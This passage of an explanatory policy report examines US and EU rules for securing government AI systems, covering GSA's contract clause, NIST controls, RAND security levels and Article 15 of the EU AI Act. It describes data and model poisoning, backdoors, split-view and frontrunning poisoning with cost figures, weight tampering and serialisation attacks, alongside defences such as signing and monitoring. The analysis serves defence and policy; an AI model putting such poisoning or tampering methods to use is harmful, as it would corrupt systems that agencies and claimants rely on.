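| AI covered | Any AI system under the 2022 Act | Large language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Due within 72 hours | Notice of any confirmed or suspected security incident, then daily updates | Notice of incidents affecting those who handle government data, then daily updates | Notice of a material violation of the clause |
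| Due within 7 days | Notice of changes that weaken safeguards or performance | Notice of changes that weaken safeguards or performance | Notice of changes that weaken safeguards or performance |
| Companies below the main contractor | The main contractor answers for them | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data |
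| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Preference for US companies; ban on components that adversary governments control | Origin terms need not reach fully open models or open-source components |

The clause now covers document and productivity tools that contain a large language model, which the June draft would have exempted if they were common commercial products. In this respect, the clause is broader than the underlying statute. It does not cover contractors' own internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

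### Weights and algorithms

The new title of GSA's June draft suggests that the agency narrowed its aim from protecting systems to protecting data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the draft as setting requirements for data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. The new title changed little for model weights, because the March draft had given them little protection.

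That draft required safeguards against "loss, damage, destruction, unauthorized alteration, or corruption", which is close to the wording of the 2022 Act. But GSA applied them only to Government Data, which covered the system's outputs and the government's inputs, including standing instructions, documents and knowledge bases. The supplier of the benefits agency's assistant would have had to protect the policy manual from tampering, but would have had no equivalent duty for the base model's weights, which remained the supplier's property.

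The draft treated fine-tuned models differently. If the supplier fine-tuned a model specifically for the agency, the government owned the result, and the supplier had to keep it confidential and reserve it for the government. Confidentiality stops a supplier from copying the model or selling it elsewhere, but does not stop anyone from changing the weights. On a literal reading, the draft protected the agency's fine-tuning data against unauthorised alteration but not the model trained on them.

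Two other terms partly filled the gap. The March draft used FISMA's definition of an incident, which includes threats to the integrity of information and information systems. A supplier that discovered an intruder had accessed its model's weights would have had to report it within 72 hours. The government could also run its own automated tests on the live system at any time. Both terms help after tampering has happened, and the reporting duty helps only if the supplier notices the tampering.

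The main loss of coverage came from changing "AI systems" to "large language models". The March draft covered the benefits agency's fraud model, which selects the claims that investigators see. The June draft and the text in force do not, because the model produces a score and no text. The clause still covers the assistant that summarises files for investigators. FISMA still applies to the fraud model, but the agency has to write its own contract terms on incident reports, change notices and testing.

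### Notice of changes

The seven-day notice matters most to an agency that rents its model. It applies to any material change that increases bias, weakens safety restrictions, makes answers less truthful, or makes the system less effective. The supplier must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and the harm it found.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the notice is not an advance warning, because the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the problem. Suppose the supplier updates the model behind the benefits agency's assistant and discovers a week later that it now invents rule numbers. The agency might not hear about it until two weeks after the change, when investigators have closed many of the affected cases. A supplier that doesn't test for invented rule numbers may never identify the problem, and then it owes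 no notice.

When a supplier replaces one model with another, the clause requires it to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use both for at least 30 days if the new model is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. This wording has not changed since March. Requiring reasonable efforts does not guarantee the overlap, and Zava adds that the window is "just a countdown" for a buyer with no tests of its own.

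The clause lets an agency that has tests run them on the system as its own staff use it, with its own settings and connected documents, because a supplier's demonstration model can behave differently from the one in service. In the March draft, GSA also classed the government's tests as Government Data, which suppliers may not use for training, so a supplier could not legitimately train its model on the answers. Under the text in force, the supplier need only make its best efforts to provide the tools for such testing, where the March draft used "must".

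For systems that take several steps to answer a request, the supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded steps, including which documents the system retrieved. If someone had altered a page of the policy manual, an investigator could use this summary to find it. The summary would help much less if someone had altered the model's weights. The clause states that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning.

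The March draft let an agency and a supplier rewrite the change-notice and data-handling terms for a particular order, but not the incident-reporting terms or the rules on foreign AI. An agency in a hurry could have given up the testing period to get a better price.

### Which suppliers the clause reaches

The company that signs a government contract often did not train the model it sells. The benefits agency might buy its assistant from an integrator that rents the model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud company's hardware. The agency's requirements bind the developer only if the contract includes flow-down terms, which the main contractor must impose on its own suppliers.

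The March draft made the main contractor responsible for everyone below it. The June draft instead had four supplementary clauses, one each for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these clauses would apply to companies with no part in the government contract.

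Suppliers objected that they could not deliver this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that most contractors integrate models they do not control. Open-weight models are even more difficult, because a developer that has published a file for anyone to download has no contract with the integrator and may not know the integrator exists. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called these flow-down obligations unworkable, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to exempt open-weight developers that don't host their models for customers.

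The industry disagreed on who should carry the duties instead. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers of large language models and leave out most companies that provide services built on them. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes its own models, argued nearly the opposite: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA came closer to Nvidia's position. The main contractor must now pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use its best efforts to vet them.

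The rule protects confidentiality well, since only a company that holds the benefits agency's files can leak them, but it does little for integrity. An open-weight developer that never sees a claim still chose the training data and set the weights. If someone poisoned those data to create a backdoor, the downloaded model contains it, and the clause doesn't require the developer to report it. The integrator has a duty of care in choosing its subcontractors, but that duty doesn't extend to the developer, which isn't a subcontractor.

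GSA could not have imposed the duty on open-weight developers, because they are not parties to the contract. It could have made integrators responsible for checking the model themselves, for instance by requiring evidence of its provenance and tests for known kinds of tampering. Although this would have added some cost for small integrators, the government could have enforced the requirement through its contract with them.

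The final text drew warmer reactions than the drafts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw several areas that could keep technology companies out of government work. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had used the comments to cut duplicate burdens and make the clause commercially workable. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, did not comment.

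Some complaints remain about the grounds on which the government can judge a model. GSA reserves the right to assess models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that different people could read that last phrase very differently. The wording could affect whether a model stays available, because the government may now suspend a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problem.

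### Where a model comes from

GSA's March draft allowed only American AI systems and banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, the ban would have ruled out an American model that used a machine learning library written in Canada. Since almost every large AI system includes some open-source code from abroad, few suppliers could honestly have promised to comply.

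The June draft replaced the test of nationality with one of control by an adversary government. According to PolicyRisk, the outright ban applied only to components that an entity under such a government's direction or control had developed, managed or operated, but contractors had to make as much use as possible of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its law. PSC welcomed the move towards judging foreign ownership by risk. However, Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the rules might exclude open-source AI.

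GSA responded by distinguishing fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public, from open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down to the makers of fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

This distinction is sensible because, if the training data and code are public, outsiders can search them for poisoned examples, and a well-funded laboratory could repeat the training. With the weights alone, they can only test the model's behaviour, which is a poor way to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. But publishing the data does not ensure that anyone examines them, and a large language model learns from far more text than people can read.

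The argument for keeping Chinese open-weight models out of government work is that the Chinese government could make a developer plant a backdoor. Agencies have no dependable test for backdoors. But a rule on origin works only if suppliers tell the truth about which model they started from. A company can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under an American name, and without a record of provenance the agency sees only the final product.

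Chinese open-weight models are often cheap and easy to adapt, and an agency that runs its own copy is unusually well protected against outside interference, because the developer cannot change the weights or switch the model off, as an American supplier that rents out a model can. A benefits agency would have a strong case for refusing to let a Chinese open-weight model decide which claims to investigate, but a much weaker case for refusing to let one sort public reports by subject on an isolated machine. GSA's rules depend much more on who controls a component and how open it is than on what the agency will use it for.

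### When the supplier withdraws a model

A supplier can disable a government system without any hostile intent by retiring the model it runs on, and developers routinely retire models. According to Zava, Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days to move to another model. OpenAI had also scheduled the shutdown of one of its testing tools for 30 November, so a customer that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a replacement model.

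Under the clause, if another company controls the model's retirement date, the main contractor need only tell the agency about the retirement within five business days of hearing of it, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. It does not have to keep the old model running. This is realistic, since the contractor cannot force the developer to maintain an old model, but it falls well short of M-24-18's advice that the agency should keep access to the components for as long as it needs them.

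An agency that owns a fine-tuned model may be unable to run it once the supplier retires the base model. Fine-tuning often produces a small set of additional weights that work only with the base model, which the supplier keeps. When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" and all backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects against later theft or misuse, but the agency loses its model if it has not taken a copy first.

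Financial remedies are modest. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the supplier is liable for the cost of taking the system out of service only up to 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Replacing a system used across an agency could easily cost more, though suppliers might not bid if their liability were unlimited.

### Disagreement over permitted uses

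A supplier can also leave a model running but restrict how the government uses it. Most developers have use policies that forbid certain applications. They enforce these policies by training the model to refuse such requests and by adding filters and standing instructions.

GSA's March draft would have overridden such policies. It gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. But it explicitly did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier would therefore have had to remove a filter that blocked a request, but could have left in place a refusal trained into the weights. Agencies would have found it hard to tell whether a filter or the model's training had caused a particular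 refusal.

The June draft dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause in force still takes precedence over a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict. But without a term on permitted uses, the clause does not conflict with a supplier's use policy, so the supplier can keep that policy.

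*The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) connects the clause to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. In early 2026 the department wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to lift limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

The department argued that the law and elected officials should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. If commanders come to rely on a model, a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from scattered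 records that the government may lawfully obtain.

In late February the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. The order was itself a cause of inoperability, because agencies that had built tools on the company's models had to plan for losing them. Nobody had tampered with the software, and Anthropic was willing to keep providing it within the limits it had set.

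The dispute exposes a gap in the 2022 Act, which requires contracts to consider security against misuse but does not specify whose rules define misuse. Suppose an analyst with proper authority uses a model to compile profiles of thousands of citizens from records the government lawfully holds. The agency would see this as authorised use, and would see a supplier that blocked it as having made the system inoperable. But a supplier whose policy forbids mass surveillance would see the analyst's work as misuse, and the block as the kind of safeguard that contracts must consider under the Act.

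The statute allows misuse to be judged by the government's rules alone or by the supplier's policy as well. If only the government's rules count, no lawful use by an agency can be misuse, and the supplier's knowledge of what the model does badly has no legal weight. If the supplier's policy also counts, the supplier can change what "misuse" means during the contract by revising that policy online. A contract can reduce these problems by fixing the list of prohibited uses at signature, naming who decides disputed cases, and requiring notice before either side cuts off the service.

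## The technical controls that standards and guidance name

An assessor needs a specific requirement to check, such as "the server refuses to load a weights file without a valid signature", and evidence that the supplier meets it. A contract that says only that the supplier must secure the model's weights is too vague to assess. The US government takes most of its specific requirements from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems.

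### From a general duty to a specific check

Each control in the catalogue has a code and a short requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces control SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for it at an "organization-defined frequency". The benefits agency might fill in "every quarter". An assessor can then ask for the last four test reports, interview the staff who ran the tests, and try to copy a file out.

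Control SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, but leaves a blank for the organisation to list which items it covers. An agency that lists its operating system but omits the file containing its AI model's weights can pass SI-7 without protecting the weights.

An agency first rates the potential harm from a system failure as low, moderate or high. The rating determines a starting set of controls, called a baseline, which the agency adjusts to its own risks. FISMA and the standards under it make the catalogue of controls binding on civilian agencies. National security systems follow a separate instruction that draws on the same controls.

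Two sets of international guidance fill in details that the catalogue lacks. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains with agencies, including the NSA, from seven other countries. It covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. Neither set of guidance is binding, but an agency can copy either into a contract.

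### Hashing and signing the fraud model

Suppose the fraud-screening model has thirty weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, so that the whole file is 120 bytes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and there is no published practical method for making two different files with the same one. The agency protects the file in three steps:

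1. When training ends, a program computes the hash of the file.
2. The official who approves the model signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.
3. Whenever the scoring server starts, it computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If they don't match, the server refuses to load the file and alerts staff.

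Now suppose the weight on "changed bank account last month" is 0.75, and the first of its 32 bits records the sign. If an intruder flips that bit, the weight becomes −0.75, and a recent change of bank account makes a claim look safer. The other 959 bits of the file stay the same, but the new hash will differ from the old one in about half of its 256 bits. The chance that the two hashes match is about 1 in 10^77, and the server refuses the file if they differ.

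Signing the hash of a model's weights matters because an intruder who can replace the weights can often replace a hash stored beside them, but cannot sign the new hash without the private key.

The same check passes a model that someone poisoned before the official signed it. Suppose a corrupt employee goes through the old claims before training and marks frauds that followed a change of bank account as honest. Training then sets the weight to −0.75, so the model treats such a change as a sign that a claim is honest. The official signs the model, and the server loads it every morning. The server checks only that a file matches what the official signed, so it would reject the intruder's file and accept the employee's even if the two were identical, byte for byte. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures on published datasets likewise verify a file only against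 its source, and miss any change made before publication.

Model signing also has smaller gaps. An older model still has a valid signature, so an intruder could put it back into service unless the server also checks the version number. Checking the signature when the model loads does not detect later changes in the server's memory. If the agency retrains every week, someone has to approve 52 files a year. If the agency automates the signing, the signature proves that its own pipeline produced the file, but not that a person reviewed it.

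NSA, CISA and FBI recommend signing training and fine-tuning datasets with quantum-resistant digital signatures, because a powerful enough quantum computer could forge most older kinds of signature.

### Controls on training data

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that the original dataset be signed and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. They also recommend an append-only log of changes, where users can add entries but cannot alter old ones. Such logs commonly store the hash of each entry in the next entry. If a caseworker changes an old verdict from "fraud" to "honest", the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the next one. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the whole database.

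An append-only log protects mainly against unauthorised alteration. It also helps with recovery. If the agency learns that an investigator took bribes, it can find every verdict that person recorded and retrain without them. Until then, the false verdicts look like any others, since the investigator had permission to enter them. The log can also conflict with rules on deleting personal records, and the agencies accept that operators may need to delete old material. One solution is to keep the records elsewhere and store only their hashes in the log.

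Hashes can help protect some outside data. Certain public datasets are lists of web addresses from which the developer downloads pictures or text. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put something else there, which is called split-view poisoning. NSA, CISA and FBI estimate that an effective attack costs about $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for one. To defend against this, the curator publishes a hash of each item, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match.

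Hashes don't stop frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled copy of the site. The hash still matches because the official copy contained the malicious text from the start. According to the same guidance, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Sites can copy pages in random order or hold edits for review before copying them, but reviewers may miss a subtle edit. Text crawled from the open web is even harder to protect because it has no trusted original to hash. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet such text not to use it for now.

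Organisations can instead screen the data itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises them to hold outside data on isolated machines, scan it automatically, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. Developers can also remove statistical outliers, or train several models on different parts of the data and investigate any that behaves differently.

NSA, CISA and FBI call filtering large training sets "a best-effort endeavor". Thiergart and colleagues would require both human review and automated detection, along with a record of which detector version screened which data, so that staff can scan it again when detectors improve. They still judge the best available measures insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A filter that removes outliers may also discard honest but unusual claims.

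Monitoring for drift starts with comparing new inputs with the training data. If the average rent on a claim was $900 in the training data and is now $1,150, a statistical test will flag the difference quickly. But the test won't show whether the scores have become less accurate. The agency needs to know which claims were fraudulent to measure that, and it pays most claims that score below 0.8 without investigating them.

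Investigating a random 1% of the claims the agency now pays automatically would add at most 100 investigations a week and give a fair estimate of how much fraud the model misses. The same sample would catch some tampering. If a fraud ring used a backdoor to get 500 claims paid in a year, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993). Investigators would still have to recognise the claim as fraud and work out why the model had missed it.

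The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the reference data, which the agency compares with current results, also need protection. Someone who can edit these data can hide drift or sabotage.

### Controls on weights

#### Access and encryption

Control AC-6, least privilege, limits each person and program to the access they need. In its draft outline for predictive AI, NIST suggests separate identities for training pipelines, the services that run the model, and monitoring agents, with service accounts restricted to particular datasets and model files. In the benefits agency, the scoring service could read the weights but not change them, and the training pipeline could write a new version but not deploy it. An intruder who took over the public-facing scoring service could not then alter the stored weights.

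Restricting access reduces unauthorised alteration, theft and some misuse, but not when the person responsible still has access. Experts whom RAND (2024) interviewed about protecting the weights of frontier models disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

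Encryption mainly protects against theft, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend it for data in storage, in transit and during processing. Some forms of encryption let an attacker flip bits in a file without knowing its contents, so the agency still needs a digital signature to detect changes. Encryption also adds a new way for a system to become inoperable, since an agency that loses its only key can no longer decrypt the model.

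#### Protected hardware

A conventional server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and its administrators, or an intruder with the same access, can then read or change them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps the decrypted weights in a part of memory that the rest of the machine cannot reach. It also signs a statement of which software it is running, a process called attestation, and the owner releases the decryption key only if the statement matches the approved software.

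The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. By March 2026 commercial chips offered some of it, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a separate central processor, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip. Current designs also do not prevent an attacker from extracting data by combining several permitted operations.

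Even perfect hardware would leave poisoning untouched. A protected chip would run the corrupt employee's model just as it runs a sound one.

#### File formats that cannot run code

Saving a model to a file is called serialisation. Some older file formats store the model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it, and the loading program runs any instructions it finds. In a model serialisation attack, someone adds another instruction, such as a command to download more software. It runs with all the engineer's permissions as soon as the engineer opens the file, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards. Researchers have found such files on public model-sharing sites.

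The remedy is a format that holds only numbers and labels, or a setting that makes the loader ignore everything else. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using these wherever possible because they rarely have significant downsides. This is one of the cheapest safeguards in either set of guidance, and among the easiest to assess, since an assessor can check which formats the agency's systems accept.

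Weights stored in a safe format can still contain a backdoor, or pieces of malicious software hidden among the numbers. Another program has to extract and run that software. The Australian guidance suggests pruning (removing some weights), compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model to break up hidden software, though this often reduces performance.

### Controls on operation

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping a registry of the model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Any version in service that isn't in the registry is then unauthorised. The organisation should also obtain an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and can include the sources of a model's training data, though the list's reliability depends on the supplier who wrote it.

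A registry should record more than model weights. NIST calls for an AI system's baseline configuration to include code, pipelines and settings too, and for agencies to analyse the effect of changing any of them. For the investigators' assistant, the agency should also record versions of the standing instructions and the policy manual.

Rolling back a faulty version depends on the same records. Suppose the agency switches from yearly to monthly incomes and retrains the model to match. If it later restores the old weights but keeps the new code, the model will read an income of $24,000 a year as $2,000 a year. Staff might discover this mistake during an emergency unless the agency first runs the restored version on a few hundred stored claims and checks that it reproduces the original scores.

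Offline backups protect against deletion and ransomware, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. Criminals can also encrypt a backup that stays connected to the network. Poireault (2026), in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, describes RAID-AI, a tool meant to help organisations assess how prepared they are for ransomware attacks on AI systems.

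Backups preserve poisoned data along with everything else. If someone altered the claims data three months before anybody noticed, the agency needs a backup from before the alteration. The agency also cannot back up a rented model, because it never had the model file.

Rate limits can cap the requests made to a service or the claims each person submits. A cap on requests makes it harder to overload the service, or to learn how a model works by querying it repeatedly. Neither cap does much against an organised fraud ring. If the agency accepts five claims a month from each person, a ring with 200 stolen identities can still submit 1,000 a month.

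An output limit caps how fast data can leave the machine that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Copying the fraud model's 120 bytes would take a thousandth of a second. Thiergart and colleagues rely on output limits as a last barrier against theft, but acknowledge that they work only if the model is much larger than the answers it sends out. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits even for frontier models. Some thought them extremely useful and saw no need for them to hinder legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive.

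### Which documents are finished, and whom they bind

NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI through overlays, which select controls for a particular kind of system and explain how to apply them. It plans five volumes: an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. NIST has published text on individual controls only for the predictive AI volume, in the January 2026 outline.

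The schedule has slipped. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two drafts to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June. When NIST updated the project's page with the project's new name on 20 October, the outline was still the newest text listed there. NIST intends to finish all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources".

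The overlays will be optional, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. The overlays could gain more force indirectly, because under section 1513 the Department of Defense must build its contractor framework on NIST documents.

The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes the results an organisation should achieve, to three topics: securing AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with an initial public draft in 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in November the web page for the profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

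NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft gives assessors a useful common vocabulary and lists attacks and mitigations, but it does not yet list checks for assessors to carry out.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 catalogue | In force | Federal agencies, which choose and adjust the controls |
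| Joint guidance on AI data security | Published May 2025 | Nobody |
| Joint guidance on AI supply chains | Published October 2025, updated March 2026 | Nobody |
| NIST overlays for AI | Outline of the predictive volume | Nobody; optional when finished |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft under review | Nobody |
| SL5 Standard for AI Security | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Nobody |

An agency buying a model in 2026 must therefore follow a catalogue that contains little about AI, while several documents written about AI are optional.

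### RAND's security levels and their successors

A control specifies what to do but not how strong an attacker it will stop. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for the weights of frontier models, each defined by the attacker it should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 is meant to stop professionals who take easy opportunities. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. A level 4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

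RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Level 5 also requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. The 32 people it interviewed disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

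RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, and expressly excluded integrity and availability. A developer could meet its measures for level 4 and still train on poisoned data. The levels are therefore a poor measure of compliance with the 2022 Act, which omits theft. They also assume very large models, but many of the models that agencies use to score claims or predict breakdowns are smaller.

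A later standard by Thiergart and colleagues, of the non-profit SL5 Task Force, covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. They wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53 and assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so the first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Under their plan, any code must be tested and signed before it runs near the weights.

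*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies RAND's approach to the know-how behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways to steal this know-how and proposes five levels of protection. Someone can give away a training method in a short conversation, so the paper's main remedy is to limit how many people know the whole method. The 2022 Act does not include theft or disclosure among its four harms, although its word "algorithms" might be read to cover such know-how.

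### Whether AI needs controls of its own

Many security specialists regard AI as software that existing rules can cover with some additions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre leans towards this view. It tells organisations to treat AI hardware like any other integrated technology and to check AI software as they would other software, though it adds several techniques specific to models. Waters reports that NIST's concept paper takes the same approach.

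The January outline shows that the changes can be small. NIST drafted AI-specific text for 11 controls without proposing to reword any requirement. It added explanation to all 11 and filled in a blank in the control for vulnerability scanning. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline that NIST assumes agencies already apply, so an agency would have more to do, but all of it would come from the existing catalogue.

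This approach is practical because agencies already have staff, assessors and authorisation procedures that use SP 800-53, and a separate set of rules would take years to write. Separate rules might also draw attention away from ordinary weaknesses. For example, an intruder with an administrator's password can replace a weights file without knowing anything about machine learning.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that poisoned training examples can alter a model's learned behaviour and may leave no obvious trace in the finished model for a security tool to flag. It also argues that integrity has no framework comparable to RAND's for confidentiality, while companies already protect availability because outages cost them money. The paper slightly overstates how well availability is protected, since the same commercial incentives lead suppliers to retire old models that agencies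 still depend on. It is mostly right about integrity. The SL5 standard includes integrity as an objective, but nobody has defined integrity levels like those RAND defined for theft.

They recommend four kinds of defence. The first two, securing the infrastructure and auditing the data, extend familiar practice. The third is auditing the model itself, by testing its behaviour and searching its weights for malicious patterns. The fourth, which they call AI control, is trying to detect and block harmful behaviour while the model is in use, because the model may be compromised despite every check.

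Thiergart and colleagues classify poisoned data as malicious code under control SI-3, so that the usual requirements for scanning and alerts apply. But a virus scanner works because a virus contains harmful instructions, whereas a poisoned claim is an ordinary record with the wrong verdict. An agency could scan every record, document the scan and satisfy an assessor, and still have little chance of finding the poisoned ones.

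A new control wouldn't solve this by itself. If NIST added a control for detecting backdoors, assessors would still have no dependable way to check it. NIST has asked reviewers whether the catalogue needs new controls at all. There is a stronger case for changing what assessors accept as evidence. A pass for a signed file means that nobody has changed the file since an official approved it, while a pass on a behavioural test may mean only that the agency ran the test and met a threshold it had chosen itself.

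Continuing checks are easier to justify. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presents as support for constantly monitoring and updating AI systems. SP 800-53 already has a control for continuous monitoring, CA-7, which the benefits agency could use to require investigation of a random 1% of the claims it pays automatically. This safeguard doesn't depend on anyone finding a flaw in the weights. An assessor could check it by asking for the list of sampled claims and the investigators' findings.

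## How other governments frame the duty

American law mostly instructs officials, who write terms for suppliers. The European Union has instead made security a condition of selling certain AI systems or putting them into use, much as it does for lifts and medical devices. The United Kingdom has published a voluntary code. Neither the EU rules nor the UK code repeats the 2022 Act's list of four harms, but both address most of the same concerns and some that American law leaves out.

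### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's security rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers attacks and faults in separate paragraphs.

A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the supplier's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems:

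- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

This list covers two cases that the American texts leave open. The first is a fraudster who words a claim so that it scores below 0.8. That input is designed to make the model err, so the supplier needs a defence against it, whereas the 2022 Act covers it only if someone counts it as misuse. The second is a supplier that builds on a downloaded model containing a backdoor, which GSA's clause does not require integrators to check for.

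Article 15 of the EU AI Act is weaker against insiders than against outsiders. It refers to "unauthorised third parties", which hardly describes a corrupt agency employee who has permission to edit the records and marks fraudulent cases as honest. The sentence on data poisoning does not specify who does the poisoning, so a court might read it more broadly.

High-risk systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their environment, and must perform consistently throughout their life. These requirements cover drift better than any enacted American provision. If rising rents make a model's scores less accurate, the supplier cannot excuse the errors on the grounds that nobody attacked the model.

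Systems that continue to learn after release must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The fraud model has such a loop if periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn. A new kind of fraud that scores 0.3 never reaches an investigator, so the next version does not learn to catch it.

Protection against shutdown is thinner. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans only as methods that suppliers may use.

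Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is that attacks and innocent causes can look alike because, as they explain, either can change a model's outputs by affecting the model, its inputs or its training data. If the fraud model's accuracy falls, the supplier may not know for weeks whether the cause is a change in rents or deliberate data poisoning. Yet the Act requires as much resilience "as possible" against faults and only "appropriate" measures against attacks. Read literally, it requires more protection against faults than against attacks, which legislators can hardly have intended.

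### Which systems and organisations the Act covers

The high-risk fields in the Act's Annex III include employment, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The fraud model helps decide who gets a benefit without delay, so it is probably high-risk. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk and meet certain conditions, but the supplier must document that assessment before the system goes on sale. A supplier might seek the exemption on the grounds that the model only picks claims for a person to examine, but a model that scores individual claimants would have difficulty qualifying for it.

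The assistant that summarises files for investigators is more likely than the fraud model to fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act. If it does, Article 15 would protect only the agency's fraud model, and GSA's clause would protect only the assistant.

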